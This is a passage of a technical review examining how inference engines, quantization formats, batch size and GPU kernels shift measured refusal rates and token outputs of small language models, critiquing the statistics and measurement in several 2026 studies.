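Part of the gap may come from the keyword detector. Banterhearts also had a second language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judge the replies to the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts for all three models, 660 per configuration. It measured how well the judge and the detector agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a is the share of replies on which they agree and e the share expected by chance, then

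κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was between 0.11 and 0.16, which indicates very weak agreement.

The same figures also reveal how often the judge saw a refusal. If the detector labels a share k of the replies as refusals and the judge a share j, chance agreement is e = kj + (1 − k)(1 − j). For vLLM, a was 0.674 and κ was 0.130, so e was about 0.626. The detector's share, k, was 0.636. Solving for j gives 0.96. The same calculation for all four configurations gives:

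| Share of replies labelled as refusals | Ollama, Q4_K_M | Ollama, Q8_0 | vLLM, FP16 | TGI, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | 81% | 85% | 64% | 61% |
| Judge (calculated) | 99% | 99% | 96% | 94% |

The 8-bit versions on Ollama refused 21 percentage points more often than the originals on vLLM according to the detector, but about 3 points more often according to the judge. The judge classified only about 26 replies on vLLM as non-refusals. Even if all 26 came from Llama 3.2 1B, the judge would still have counted 88 percent of that model's replies as refusals, compared with the detector's 52 percent.

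Banterhearts acknowledges that the detector misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". The detector could therefore produce a false gap of the kind Abbas and colleagues describe if the models phrase their refusals differently on each stack.

The judge may have erred in the other direction. Its categories included partial refusals, and if these counted as safe, a reply that opened with a warning and then helped would have been marked safe. Response times also suggest that the replies themselves changed. On science questions that need only a letter answer, Llama 3.2 1B was about twice as fast on vLLM as on Ollama. On AdvBench requests, it took roughly three times as long on vLLM as on Ollama, so its vLLM replies were probably much longer. They could have been harmful instructions or long-winded refusals. Human labels on a hundred or so replies from each stack would help settle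 which.

### Why all 18 equivalence tests failed

Banterhearts also tested whether any two configurations were equivalent. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small. The method of two one-sided tests starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference d is at least as large as some margin Δ. One test tries to reject d ≤ −Δ and the other d ≥ +Δ. Two configurations count as equivalent only if the data reject both. At the usual 5 percent level, this means that the 90 percent confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin:

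−Δ < D − 1.645 × SE  and  D + 1.645 × SE < Δ

Here D is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. Banterhearts set Δ at 3 percentage points and compared six pairs of configurations for each of the three models, and all 18 pairs failed.

The pairs of engines would have failed the equivalence test even if their scores had been identical. The smallest standard error of any pair was 2.2 points, and 1.645 times that is 3.6, which is more than the margin. On Llama 3.2 1B, vLLM and TGI differed by only 0.3 points, but the standard error was 3.1 points, so the interval ran from about −4.9 to 5.5. With scores as variable as these, two engines with no true difference would need about 4,400 prompts each, rather than 468, for an 80 percent chance of passing.

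Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. Banterhearts treated the two sets of replies as independent samples, although every configuration answered the same prompts. A paired analysis uses only the flips. If f is the share of prompts that flip and n the number of prompts, then

SE = √((f − D²) / n)

Across the three models, the safety labels for vLLM and TGI differed in 60 of 1,404 cases. Their scores differed by 0.6 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.3 to 1.5, so they would pass. The labels for the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions on Ollama differed in 140 cases. Their scores differed by 1.7 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1, so they would narrowly fail. These figures treat each model's answer to a prompt as independent of the other models' answers.

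Even if vLLM and TGI gave similar results on average, they would not be interchangeable on every task. With the same 16-bit weights, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 57.5 percent of the 120 jailbreak prompts on vLLM and 45.8 percent on TGI, a difference of 14 prompts.

### The same problem with AWQ and GPTQ

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a single-author preprint from June, examines whether a quantized model that still writes well needs a safety test. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in GGUF formats down to 2 bits and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

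In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while BERTScore, which measures quality by comparing a model's text with a reference text, held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were among the eleven AWQ or GPTQ versions tested. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores cannot replace a direct safety test.

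The 51 combinations match those in the April report by Banterhearts, which describes the runs in more detail. All the GGUF versions, including the 16-bit originals used as baselines, ran in Ollama. The AWQ and GPTQ ones ran in Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose model library. Format and engine therefore changed together, so each AWQ or GPTQ result for the smaller models is a diagonal comparison. The GPU may also have changed for the two largest models. Kadadekar says they ran on a rented RTX 6000 Ada, while Banterhearts says all evaluations ran on the laptop.

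The March results give a rough idea of how much this matters. If an original in Transformers refuses about as often as it does in vLLM, which uses the same file format and probably the same template, the drops become much smaller:

| Model and format | Drop from original on Ollama, points | Drop from original on vLLM, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 26.4 |
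| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, AWQ | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | 47.7 | 39.5 |

With the vLLM baseline, neither version of Llama 3.2 3B would reach the 10-point drop that Kadadekar set as the threshold for concern.

These are keyword counts, but labels from judge models suggest a smaller stack effect. According to Banterhearts, Qwen 2.5 7B, which also judged the March runs, labeled every reply from the original Llama 3.2 1B on Ollama as a refusal. By the calculation above, it labeled at least 88 percent as refusals on vLLM, so by its labels the stack accounts for at most 12 points. A different judge, Gemma 3 12B, labeled only 63 percent of the AWQ version's replies and 56 percent of the GPTQ version's as refusals, so the rest of each drop mixes the effect of quantization with the change of judge. Kadadekar also had Claude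 Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9 percent of them. This agreement supports Gemma's labels but cannot correct for a change of engine.

The quality scores also suggest that more than the rounding changed. Under GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points of BERTScore and 27 points of ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference. Rounding weights to 4 bits is unlikely to improve a model that much. Banterhearts attributes the gain to the model writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals. But according to Kadadekar, the quality prompts were tasks such as summarization, question answering and coding. A change of template or reply length between Ollama and Transformers seems a more likely cause.

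The GGUF results avoid this problem because the engine stayed the same. At Q4_K_M and above, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points according to the judge models. Llama 3.2 1B at 3 bits is one of the nine dangerous combinations because its keyword refusal rate fell by 13.6 points, but by Qwen's labels the rate fell by only 3.6 points.

The missing baseline for AWQ and GPTQ would have taken little extra work. Kadadekar loaded the 16-bit originals through Hugging Face's software to compare their internal activations with those of the quantized versions. Running the 220 harmful and jailbreak prompts on the originals there would have given each AWQ and GPTQ version a baseline on a much more similar stack.

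## Refusals that change with batch size

A model's refusals can vary even with the same engine and GPU. The reduction order can change with the batch size, which on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this is the main reason nearly all model services give varying answers at temperature 0.

### How batch size reaches the arithmetic

In a language model, normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all add up long lists of numbers, and batch size affects each operation differently.

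Normalization divides a token's activations by their root mean square, which requires adding up several thousand squares. When there are at least as many tokens as cores, each core handles whole tokens and adds up the squares in a fixed order. With only four tokens, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores.

A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU. The kernel may then use split-K, which divides each tile's sums between two or more cores. It may also use a different hardware instruction for small batches, one that adds numbers in its own order. In the lab's demonstration, multiplying a row by a matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the row was processed alone or with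 2,047 others. That difference is small relative to the running totals, which can reach about a billion before positive and negative terms cancel.

Attention also sums over the tokens in the text, because each new token draws on stored data about all the earlier ones. Its reduction order can therefore depend on how the engine divides the text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles 80 stored tokens separately from 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, but would need only four blocks in total if it handled all 128 together. When few requests are running, the kernel also splits the stored tokens into enough parts to keep the cores busy.

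The lab's own kernels use one reduction order for every batch size. For normalization and matrix multiplication, this leaves some cores idle. The attention kernel splits stored tokens into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

To see how much answers vary without this fix, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The prompt is harmless, and the answers diverged well after the point where a refusal usually starts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often refusals change.

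The fix slows generation. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers in ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 with a better attention kernel. SGLang and vLLM have since added batch-invariant modes based on this work. In vLLM, the setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns the mode on, and the *Batch Invariance* documentation lists the models that the developers have checked. The mode uses different code on different GPUs. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's account of a failing test, reports that it replaces the matrix multiplication kernels on the A100 and L4 but only changes a library setting on the H100. A result that doesn't depend on batch size can therefore still differ between GPU types.

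An evaluator can also avoid the problem by sending prompts one at a time. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B took 0.55 seconds per prompt this way on a laptop, so a test of 468 prompts would take just over four minutes. But the score would then apply to a model processing one prompt at a time, while users of a shared server mostly get answers computed in batches.

### Safety labels at six batch sizes

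In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for changes in refusals. The single-author preprint, accepted at an ICML workshop, combines four studies that Banterhearts' technical reports describe in more detail.

The first study ran Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B in vLLM, with FP16 weights and greedy decoding. Each prompt ran alone and in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Safety labels differed from the solo run in 0.51 percent of cases, and labels on general-knowledge and science questions differed in 0.14 percent. A further test sent the prompts to the engine as a single list, so that batching did not depend on separate requests arriving together, and safety labels flipped in 0.80 percent of cases.

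Most of the flips were errors by the automated refusal scorer. One reviewer read 63 candidates and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals worded differently. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 percent, apparently by multiplying the uncorrected rate of 0.6 percent by 17/63. This could be too low, because the reviewer saw only cases in which the scorer had found a change, so any flips it missed were not counted. The corrected rate is also close to the 0.14 percent for capability questions, which are scored by reading only an answer letter. Much of the apparent fragility of safety labels may therefore have come from the refusal scorer.

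"Safety label" is also a broader category than refusal. Banterhearts reran the test on 187 prompts per model, chosen because they had flipped before or scored near the boundary. The rates the project gives for each task correspond to these counts:

| Task | Comparisons | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 390 | 12 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 390 | 10 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 435 | 5 |
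| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 390 | 0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 600 | 5 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 600 | 0 |

Banterhearts compares 27 safety flips in 1,605 cases with 5 capability flips in 1,200, a fourfold difference in rate. But only the jailbreak and AdvBench prompts test refusal, and their labels flipped in 5 of 825 cases, or 0.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the capability questions. The fourfold difference comes mainly from questions about misconceptions and bias. Banterhearts counts TruthfulQA under safety, but Kadadekar's appendix lists it as a capability task.

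The evidence that batching makes models refuse less often is also weak. Banterhearts reports that 13 of 17 flips on refusal tasks in the first study went from refusal to compliance (p = 0.049). That count still includes five false flips from one AdvBench prompt, where the detector missed a curly apostrophe. Without them, the count is 8 of 12 (p of about 0.39).

### More models and mixed batches

The second study extended the comparison to 15 models. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the skew disappeared. The flip rate ranged from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39 percent for Phi-2. The direction also changed, with 159 labels flipping from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Nobody reviewed these labels by hand. If the scorer was wrong as often as in the first study, only about 65 of the 240 flips were real, and their direction is unknown.

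Kadadekar found no association between a model's flip rate and the type of safety training it had received (p = 0.942), although a sample of 15 models in four categories could detect only a strong association. An earlier analysis had found an association (p = 0.008), but Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) withdraws that result as a false positive because it rested on one model per category.

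The best predictor of flips was the share of a model's outputs whose text changed at all under batching, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is built in, since a label normally changes only if the text does. The measure is still useful for screening because an evaluator can compute it by comparing two sets of outputs, without a safety scorer.

The third study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. It placed prompts in batches of eight with different kinds of neighbours and found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points (22 of one model's 468 prompts). Batch sharing could be confirmed from the logs in only 22.1 percent of cases, and any requests that ran separately would dilute an effect.

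Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were towards the less safe answer. The 31 came from three conditions with 9 to 12 flips each, and some may be the same prompt counted two or three times. The strongest condition has a p-value of 0.006, which corresponds to 11 unsafe flips out of 12. In that condition, the net loss is ten safe answers out of 1,404 (three models with 468 prompts each), or 0.7 percentage points. The study therefore rules out a large effect of neighbouring requests, but not a small one.

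### Rerunning 55 flips with batch-invariant kernels

The fourth study tested the mechanism directly. Kadadekar took 55 cases that had flipped in the first study and ran each one alone and in a batch, first in standard vLLM and then in its batch-invariant mode. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) breaks the results down by task:

| Task | Candidates | Flips, standard vLLM | Flips, batch-invariant mode |
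|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Social bias | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 55 | 22 | 0 |

If the mode made no difference, each of the 22 flips would have been equally likely to occur in either mode, and the chance of all 22 occurring in the same mode would be 2 × 0.5²², about one in two million. The reply text is even better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scorer. It changed in 25 cases in standard vLLM and in none in batch-invariant mode. These results strongly support Thinking Machines Lab's account, at least on this GPU and engine version. For refusals, though, the evidence comes from four jailbreak prompts, three of which changed from refusal to compliance and one from compliance to refusal.

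The other 33 candidates didn't flip in either mode. Both the GPU and the engine setup had changed since Banterhearts found them. The original runs used a laptop RTX 4080, the `--enforce-eager` option, and a vLLM container tagged "latest", so the vLLM version is unknown. The rerun used vLLM 0.19.1 on an H100, and `--enforce-eager` is missing from its command. A near-tie on one GPU may have a clear winner on another. Of the 22 flips that occurred on the H100, only 15 went in the original direction.

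The batches may also have differed. For 46 of the 55 candidates, the test sent separate requests at the same time and relied on the engine to group them as before. The effect of any difference in batching can't be separated from the effect of the hardware change in these results. A second run of standard vLLM on the laptop would have shown how many flips recur on the same hardware. The batch-invariant mode could not start on the laptop because its GPU has too little shared memory, the fast memory that the GPU's cores work from.

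Turning on batch-invariant mode can change a score. When the 55 candidates ran alone, 24 scored zero in standard vLLM and 19 in batch-invariant mode, so at least five scores changed although the prompt, weights and GPU were the same. The mode makes borderline answers repeatable, but those answers may not match the ones standard vLLM gives at any batch size. An evaluator who uses the mode for a quantized version therefore needs to use it for the original as well.

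### Batch effects beside quantization effects

Kadadekar describes quantization effects as "much larger" than batch effects, and Banterhearts puts the ratio at 100 to 1. The comparison relies heavily on 2-bit versions. These are the refusal rates of the three models in Ollama, on 55 harmful and jailbreak prompts from the rerun by Banterhearts:

| Model | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
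| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 100% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% |

Reducing precision from 8 bits to 2 lowered the refusal rate by 15 to 60 percentage points, but reducing it to 4 bits changed the rate by only one or two prompts per model, and raised it for one model. In the first batch study, compliance with harmful prompts was 36.5 percent for prompts sent alone and 36.8 percent in batches. Batching thus changed the overall rate less than any of these reductions in precision did, but the ratio of 100 does not apply to the 4-bit and 8-bit versions that most people use.

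The ratio also compares two different quantities. The 0.16 percent for batching includes flips in both directions, while the tens of points for quantization are net changes. In Kaya's 8-bit models, 3 to 10 percent of labels flipped with almost no net change, so a fair comparison would count flips for both batching and quantization, using the same prompts and scorer.

These tests show little about how batching affects quantized models. Apart from the Ollama runs, the studies used mostly FP16 weights. In Ollama, scores were identical with one, four and eight simultaneous requests, but Banterhearts suspects that the engine processed the requests one after another. The models were also small, and all the tests used greedy decoding.

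### LLM-42: checking tokens afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B on H100 GPUs. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required its deterministic mode. In larger tests that ran whole workloads in that mode, throughput fell by 24 to 36 percent. They also found that the matrix multiplication kernel from Thinking Machines Lab had a peak speed 63 percent below that of NVIDIA's library, whereas the lab had estimated a loss of about 20 percent.

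LLM-42 is their alternative, built on SGLang. It lets the engine batch requests freely and checks the tokens afterwards:

1. The engine processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is running.
3. A verification pass runs the same model over those tokens again, always on the same number of tokens, with padding if necessary. Because the input shape never changes, neither does the reduction order.
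4. If the tokens match, the engine releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the verifier's token, discards everything after it and resumes from there.

The engine also replaces its stored data for the checked tokens with the verifier's, because small differences left over from the fast run could otherwise affect later tokens even when the checked tokens match.

The method adds little overhead because mismatches are rare. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, the two answers to each request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens before they diverged. When the engine verified every request, it recomputed 0.3 percent of tokens on a set of chat conversations and 11 percent on long scientific papers, the worst case. When it verified one request in 11, throughput was 911 tokens per second, more than double that of SGLang's deterministic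 mode.

LLM-42 can use existing matrix multiplication kernels because it needs a weaker property than batch invariance. For a given total input size, a token's result must not depend on its position in the batch. Most common kernels meet this condition, but one standard method of summing results across GPUs does not, so the engine has to use another. The tests covered one model on one type of GPU, and a different type could produce different tokens.

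Users set a flag to turn on verification for individual requests, and Gond and colleagues name safety audits among the tasks that need it. But if only the auditor sets the flag, everyone else receives unverified tokens. A borderline request that the model refused every time during the audit could then get an answer when an ordinary user sends it to a busy server.

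## One quantized file, different kernels

Results differ between GPUs and batch sizes because floating-point totals depend on the order of addition. Some quantized models add integers instead, and this might make them vary less than their 16-bit originals because integer totals don't depend on order. Zhu and colleagues argue that formats that round the activations vary more. Whether quantization reduces the variation depends on the format and the hardware, because an engine may run the same quantized file with different arithmetic on different GPUs.

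### Exact sums between inexact steps

In a W8A8 INT8 model, a kernel multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer. No product can exceed 128 × 128 = 16,384, and a 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so any sum of up to 131,071 products is exact. The longest sums in the linear layers of Qwen3-8B have 12,288 products, so a kernel gets the same total no matter how it divides up the work.

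Floating point returns in the next step. The kernel has to multiply the total by two scales, s_a for the token's activations and s_w for the weights, to turn it back into an ordinary value:

y = s_a · s_w · Σ aₖwₖ

The kernel then rounds y to BF16 or FP16. The scales are floating-point numbers, and kernels may apply them in different orders, which can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the total is 127 and the scales are 0.14 and 0.37. Multiplying 127 by 0.14 gives 17.78, which rounds to 17.8, and multiplying that by 0.37 gives 6.586, which rounds to 6.59. Multiplying the two scales first gives 0.0518, and multiplying that by 127 gives 6.5786, which rounds to 6.58.

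Attention and normalization usually stay in floating point, so their results still depend on the reduction order. In FP8 models, the results of matrix multiplications depend on it too, because those sums are also computed in floating point.

### Rounding can erase a difference or enlarge it

Suppose an activation in a W8A8 model, after division by its scale, is 2.4001 on one machine and 2.4003 on another. Both round to 2, and the difference disappears. If the values are 2.4999 and 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, so rounding increases the difference from 0.0002 to 1, a factor of 5,000.

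Let δ be the difference between the two machines as a fraction of a step. If the values are equally likely to fall anywhere between two integers, a rounding boundary separates them with probability δ. The average difference after rounding is then

δ × 1 + (1 − δ) × 0 = δ

which is the same as before. But the root mean square, which gives more weight to large differences, rises from δ to √δ. For δ = 0.0002, it rises from 0.0002 to 0.014. The root mean square determines the typical error when a layer adds up many independent differences. Rounding therefore tends to increase the variation between machines, unless the differences are so few and small that no activation crosses a boundary.

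These differences are often larger in a BF16 model than in this example. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by 0.4 to 0.8 percent, which is 0.01 to 0.02 for an activation near 2.5. If 100 such activations differ by one BF16 step, one or two of them will typically round to different integers. Many W8A8 models also set the scale from the largest activation of each token. If that activation differs between machines, the scale differs too, and so does every scaled activation.

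### Why 4-bit weights are not protected

Most 4-bit models that run on servers keep their activations in 16-bit floating point, as NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* specifies for AWQ, so they have no integer sums. The kernel expands each weight to 16 bits, multiplies it by the activation and adds the products in floating point. Every machine starts from the same rounded weights, but the order of addition still affects the result, as it does in the unquantized model.

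The output of an AWQ or GPTQ version should therefore vary between machines about as much as the original model's, as Zhu and colleagues also argue, unless quantization makes near-ties between candidate tokens more common.

### Exchanging one INT8 kernel

In *The Integer Alibi*, a single-author preprint from August, Chen (2026) tested how far exact integer sums keep a language model's output from changing when the kernel changes. Chen ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in W8A8 INT8 with vLLM 0.27.1 on an RTX 4090. For the linear layers, Chen compared a kernel from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, with one from Triton, a compiler for GPU code. Everything else stayed the same, including the model file, prompts, GPU, engine and greedy decoding.

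On the 1.7B model, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart. The two kernels never produced the same text as each other on either the 1.7B model (8 and 64 prompts) or the 8B model (16 prompts).

To find the source of the difference, Chen recorded the integers entering each linear layer and gave both kernels the same ones. The largest sum in the 1.7B model was about 2.4 million, roughly 1/900 of the overflow limit. FP32 can represent every integer up to 2²⁴ (16.8 million), so converting the sums to FP32 was also exact. The results still differed in 188 of the model's 196 linear layers, though only about five outputs in a million differed, always by a single BF16 step.

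The remaining possible causes were the scales and the final rounding. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two changes only its exponent, just as multiplying a decimal by ten only moves the point, so it causes no rounding in the normal range and the order of multiplication does not affect the result. Chen predicted that replacing the scales with powers of two would make all 196 layers match, and it did. All 252 layers of the 8B model also matched, although Chen had already seen an earlier result for that model.

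When Chen made the same change to the model files, rounding every weight scale to the nearest power of two, the two kernels generated identical texts on all 8 prompts for the smaller model and all 16 for the larger one. This is strong evidence that the order of scaling caused the divergence. Chen did not measure how the altered scales affect the quality of the answers, so the change isn't a practical remedy. With these scales, SGLang matched vLLM on only one prompt in eight, so the change doesn't make engines interchangeable either.

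Even five differing outputs in a million could change the text. The 1.7B model has 573,440 weight scales, one for each output that its linear layers compute for a token. At five per million, about three outputs per token differ initially, or around 900 over a 320-token prompt. Later layers mix these differences into the other activations, then round the activations again.

Chen also measured how often switching kernels changes a single token. Both kernels scored the same 64 texts of 256 tokens, so an early change could not affect later positions. The top-ranked token differed at 769 of 16,384 positions (4.7 percent). The share was 34 percent in the tenth of positions with the smallest gap between the top two logits, and it fell to zero only above a gap of about 9.

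These figures are high compared with the data from Cooper and colleagues on unquantized models, which implied a flip at roughly 0.3 percent of tokens between GPUs. Chen's differences had apparently grown well beyond a rounding step by the time they reached the logits, as expected from the argument about rounded activations. But the two studies used different models and texts, and Chen reports no 16-bit control to show how much of the 4.7 percent comes from quantization.

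In another comparison in the preprint, Chen kept the kernel the same but had the model score the text in a single pass instead of generating it token by token. This changed 8.6 percent of the tokens, more than switching kernels did. With power-of-two scales, 2.9 percent still changed, so something other than the scaling must cause that remainder. Chen could not identify the cause.

Chen compared two FP8 kernels on random matrices. As the sums grew from 512 to 32,768 products, the share of outputs that differed between the kernels rose from 8 to 53 percent, and some differed by many BF16 steps. A similar but smaller test of INT8 found two to eight differences per million outputs at every length, none larger than one step. The choice of kernel can therefore affect a single layer's result much more in one "8-bit" file than in another.

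### Identical results on ARM processors

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) reach what looks like the opposite result. They tested image classifiers rather than language models, using four Raspberry Pi computers with three types of ARM processor (the Cortex-A53, A72 and A76).

Their smallest network labelled 1,000 images. In FP32, it gave identical outputs on all four computers with the software's standard set of kernels. Switching one computer to another set, XNNPACK, changed the output for every image but none of the predicted labels. In INT8, the outputs were identical on every computer and with both sets of kernels.

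Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra then ran two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on the A72 and the A76. The A76 has an instruction that multiplies and adds four pairs of 8-bit integers at once, which the A72 lacks. ResNet50V2 ran five times as fast in INT8 as in FP32 on the A76 but no faster on the A72, so the two processors were almost certainly running different kernels. Even so, the INT8 outputs were identical on both processors for all 500 images per network. For 50 of the images, they also compared every intermediate result they could extract, including the integer sums, and found no differences.

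INT8 quantization changed the predicted label on 40 of 500 images for MobileNetV2 and 34 for ResNet50V2. All of these changes occurred on both processors, so they were due to quantization rather than the hardware.

Integer sums are exact in both studies, but the classifiers round back to integers after every layer. Their scales are also fixed in advance from sample images, so an unusual activation cannot change them. The repeated rounding matters, as an experiment on the smallest network shows. When only the input image was rounded to the 8-bit grid and the rest of the network ran in FP32, the first layer gave identical results with both sets of kernels, but the second layer's results differed again.

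Chen's models round each layer's output to BF16 instead, which then passes through floating-point operations such as attention and normalization before the engine measures a new scale and rounds to 8 bits again. A small difference can survive or grow at several of these steps. A language model also feeds each chosen token back into its input, whereas a classifier runs once per image. The ARM result is therefore good evidence about networks that use integers throughout, but it doesn't extend to W8A8 language models in vLLM.

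Even integer arithmetic can depend on order if the processor caps intermediate results. Some x86 processors, the type in most PCs, use an instruction that adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767. Suppose a kernel adds the products 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −10,000. If it pairs the two positive numbers, their sum of 36,900 is capped at 32,767 and the total is 12,767. If it pairs each positive number with a negative one, no sum reaches the cap and the kernel gets the correct total of 16,900. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra attribute INT8 differences between x86 machines to this instruction, but they rely on Intel's documentation and ran no x86 tests. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that avoids the problem.

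### One GGUF file in llama.cpp

The type of a GGUF file describes how it stores the weights, but how the activations are handled depends on the engine and the GPU. According to llama.cpp's *build.md*, the engine uses its own matrix multiplication kernels, called MMQ, by default on GPUs with 8-bit integer tensor cores. Tensor cores are hardware units that multiply small matrices, and those in NVIDIA's RTX 3000 and 4000 cards support 8-bit integers.

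The MMQ kernels round the activations to 8-bit integers in blocks of 32. They add the products within each block as integers, which is exact, then apply the block's scales and add the subtotals in floating point, which can introduce rounding error. With 4,096 inputs, there are 128 subtotals to add. A Q4_K_M file therefore runs with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on these cards, while an AWQ version of the same model in vLLM keeps its activations in 16 bits.

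NVIDIA's older V100 has tensor cores for FP16 but not for 8-bit integers. On this card, llama.cpp by default uses MMQ only up to a certain batch size, as the developer JohannesGaessler explains in *CUDA*, a correction to the engine's code. Above that size, llama.cpp expands the weights and passes them to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's general matrix library, which multiplies them by floating-point activations.

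Batch size here counts tokens, so a long prompt from a single user is a large batch. On a V100, the engine may process the prompt with floating-point activations and then generate the reply with integer ones. The first token of the reply, which often determines whether the model refuses, is computed while the engine processes the prompt. On an RTX 4090, the engine computes that token with the same weights but with activations rounded to 8 bits.

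The cuBLAS path has also changed. According to the documentation, FP16 multiplication can overflow because FP16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504. llama.cpp's release b8339 switched the V100 to FP32 for this reason and added environment variables that override the choice of precision. The compile options `GGML_CUDA_FORCE_MMQ` and `GGML_CUDA_FORCE_CUBLAS` can also force either path, so two builds of the same commit can use different arithmetic on the same card. On several AMD GPUs, the choice of path also depends on the quantization type.

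### Kernel choice in vLLM

For weight-only formats, vLLM goes through a list of candidate kernels and chooses one that supports the file and the GPU, to get the best performance. It identifies the GPU by its compute capability, NVIDIA's version number for hardware features. Users can exclude a kernel by naming it in the variable `VLLM_DISABLED_KERNELS`, which is how Chen switched between CUTLASS and Triton.

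vLLM's kernels for quantized models include Marlin, Machete and ExLlama. Red Hat's *Introducing Machete mixed input GEMM kernel* (2024) explains that Marlin was designed for the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, and that Machete is its successor for Hopper, which includes the H100. A 4-bit GPTQ file is therefore likely to run through Marlin on an A100 and Machete on an H100. The ExLlama kernel supports much older GPUs.

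The kernel for an AWQ file can change in the same way. vLLM's *Supported Hardware* for the old release 0.7.3 lists AWQ as supported on Turing GPUs such as the T4, but Marlin only on Ampere and later. In all these cases the weights are 4-bit and the activations 16-bit, so the kernels perform the same calculation with different reduction orders and slightly different rounding.

The activation precision of an FP8 file depends on the GPU. vLLM's *FP8 W8A8* says that Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPUs, the latter including the L40S and RTX 4090, run these files with FP8 weights and FP8 activations. Ampere GPUs have no FP8 arithmetic, so vLLM runs the same file there as W8A16, keeping the activations in 16 bits and using Marlin to expand the weights. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* describes the same fallback for Turing GPUs.

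This is a much larger change than a different order of addition. The FP8 type that vLLM uses for these files has three mantissa bits, so its values between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, compared with 0.125 in BF16. A scaled activation of 17.1 becomes 18 in FP8 but 17.125 in BF16. The newer H100 rounds activations to FP8 and the A100 does not, so the A100 probably stays closer to the original model. If a model refused less often on the H100, this rounding could be the cause.

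Newer formats have similar fallbacks. MXFP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format with a shared scale for each small block of numbers. On Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, vLLM can round both weights and activations to MXFP8. Its fallback for other hardware expands the weights to BF16 and leaves the activations unrounded. The fallback for NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, also multiplies in BF16, but it uses the activation scale, so it appears to imitate activation rounding. Both fallbacks have "emulation" in their names, but only the NVFP4 one seems to reproduce the calculation it replaces.

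### The same scheme or a different one

The table separates kernel changes that keep the numerical scheme from those that replace it.

| File | Change | What differs | Numerical scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 W8A8 | CUTLASS to Triton | Order of scaling and rounding | Same |
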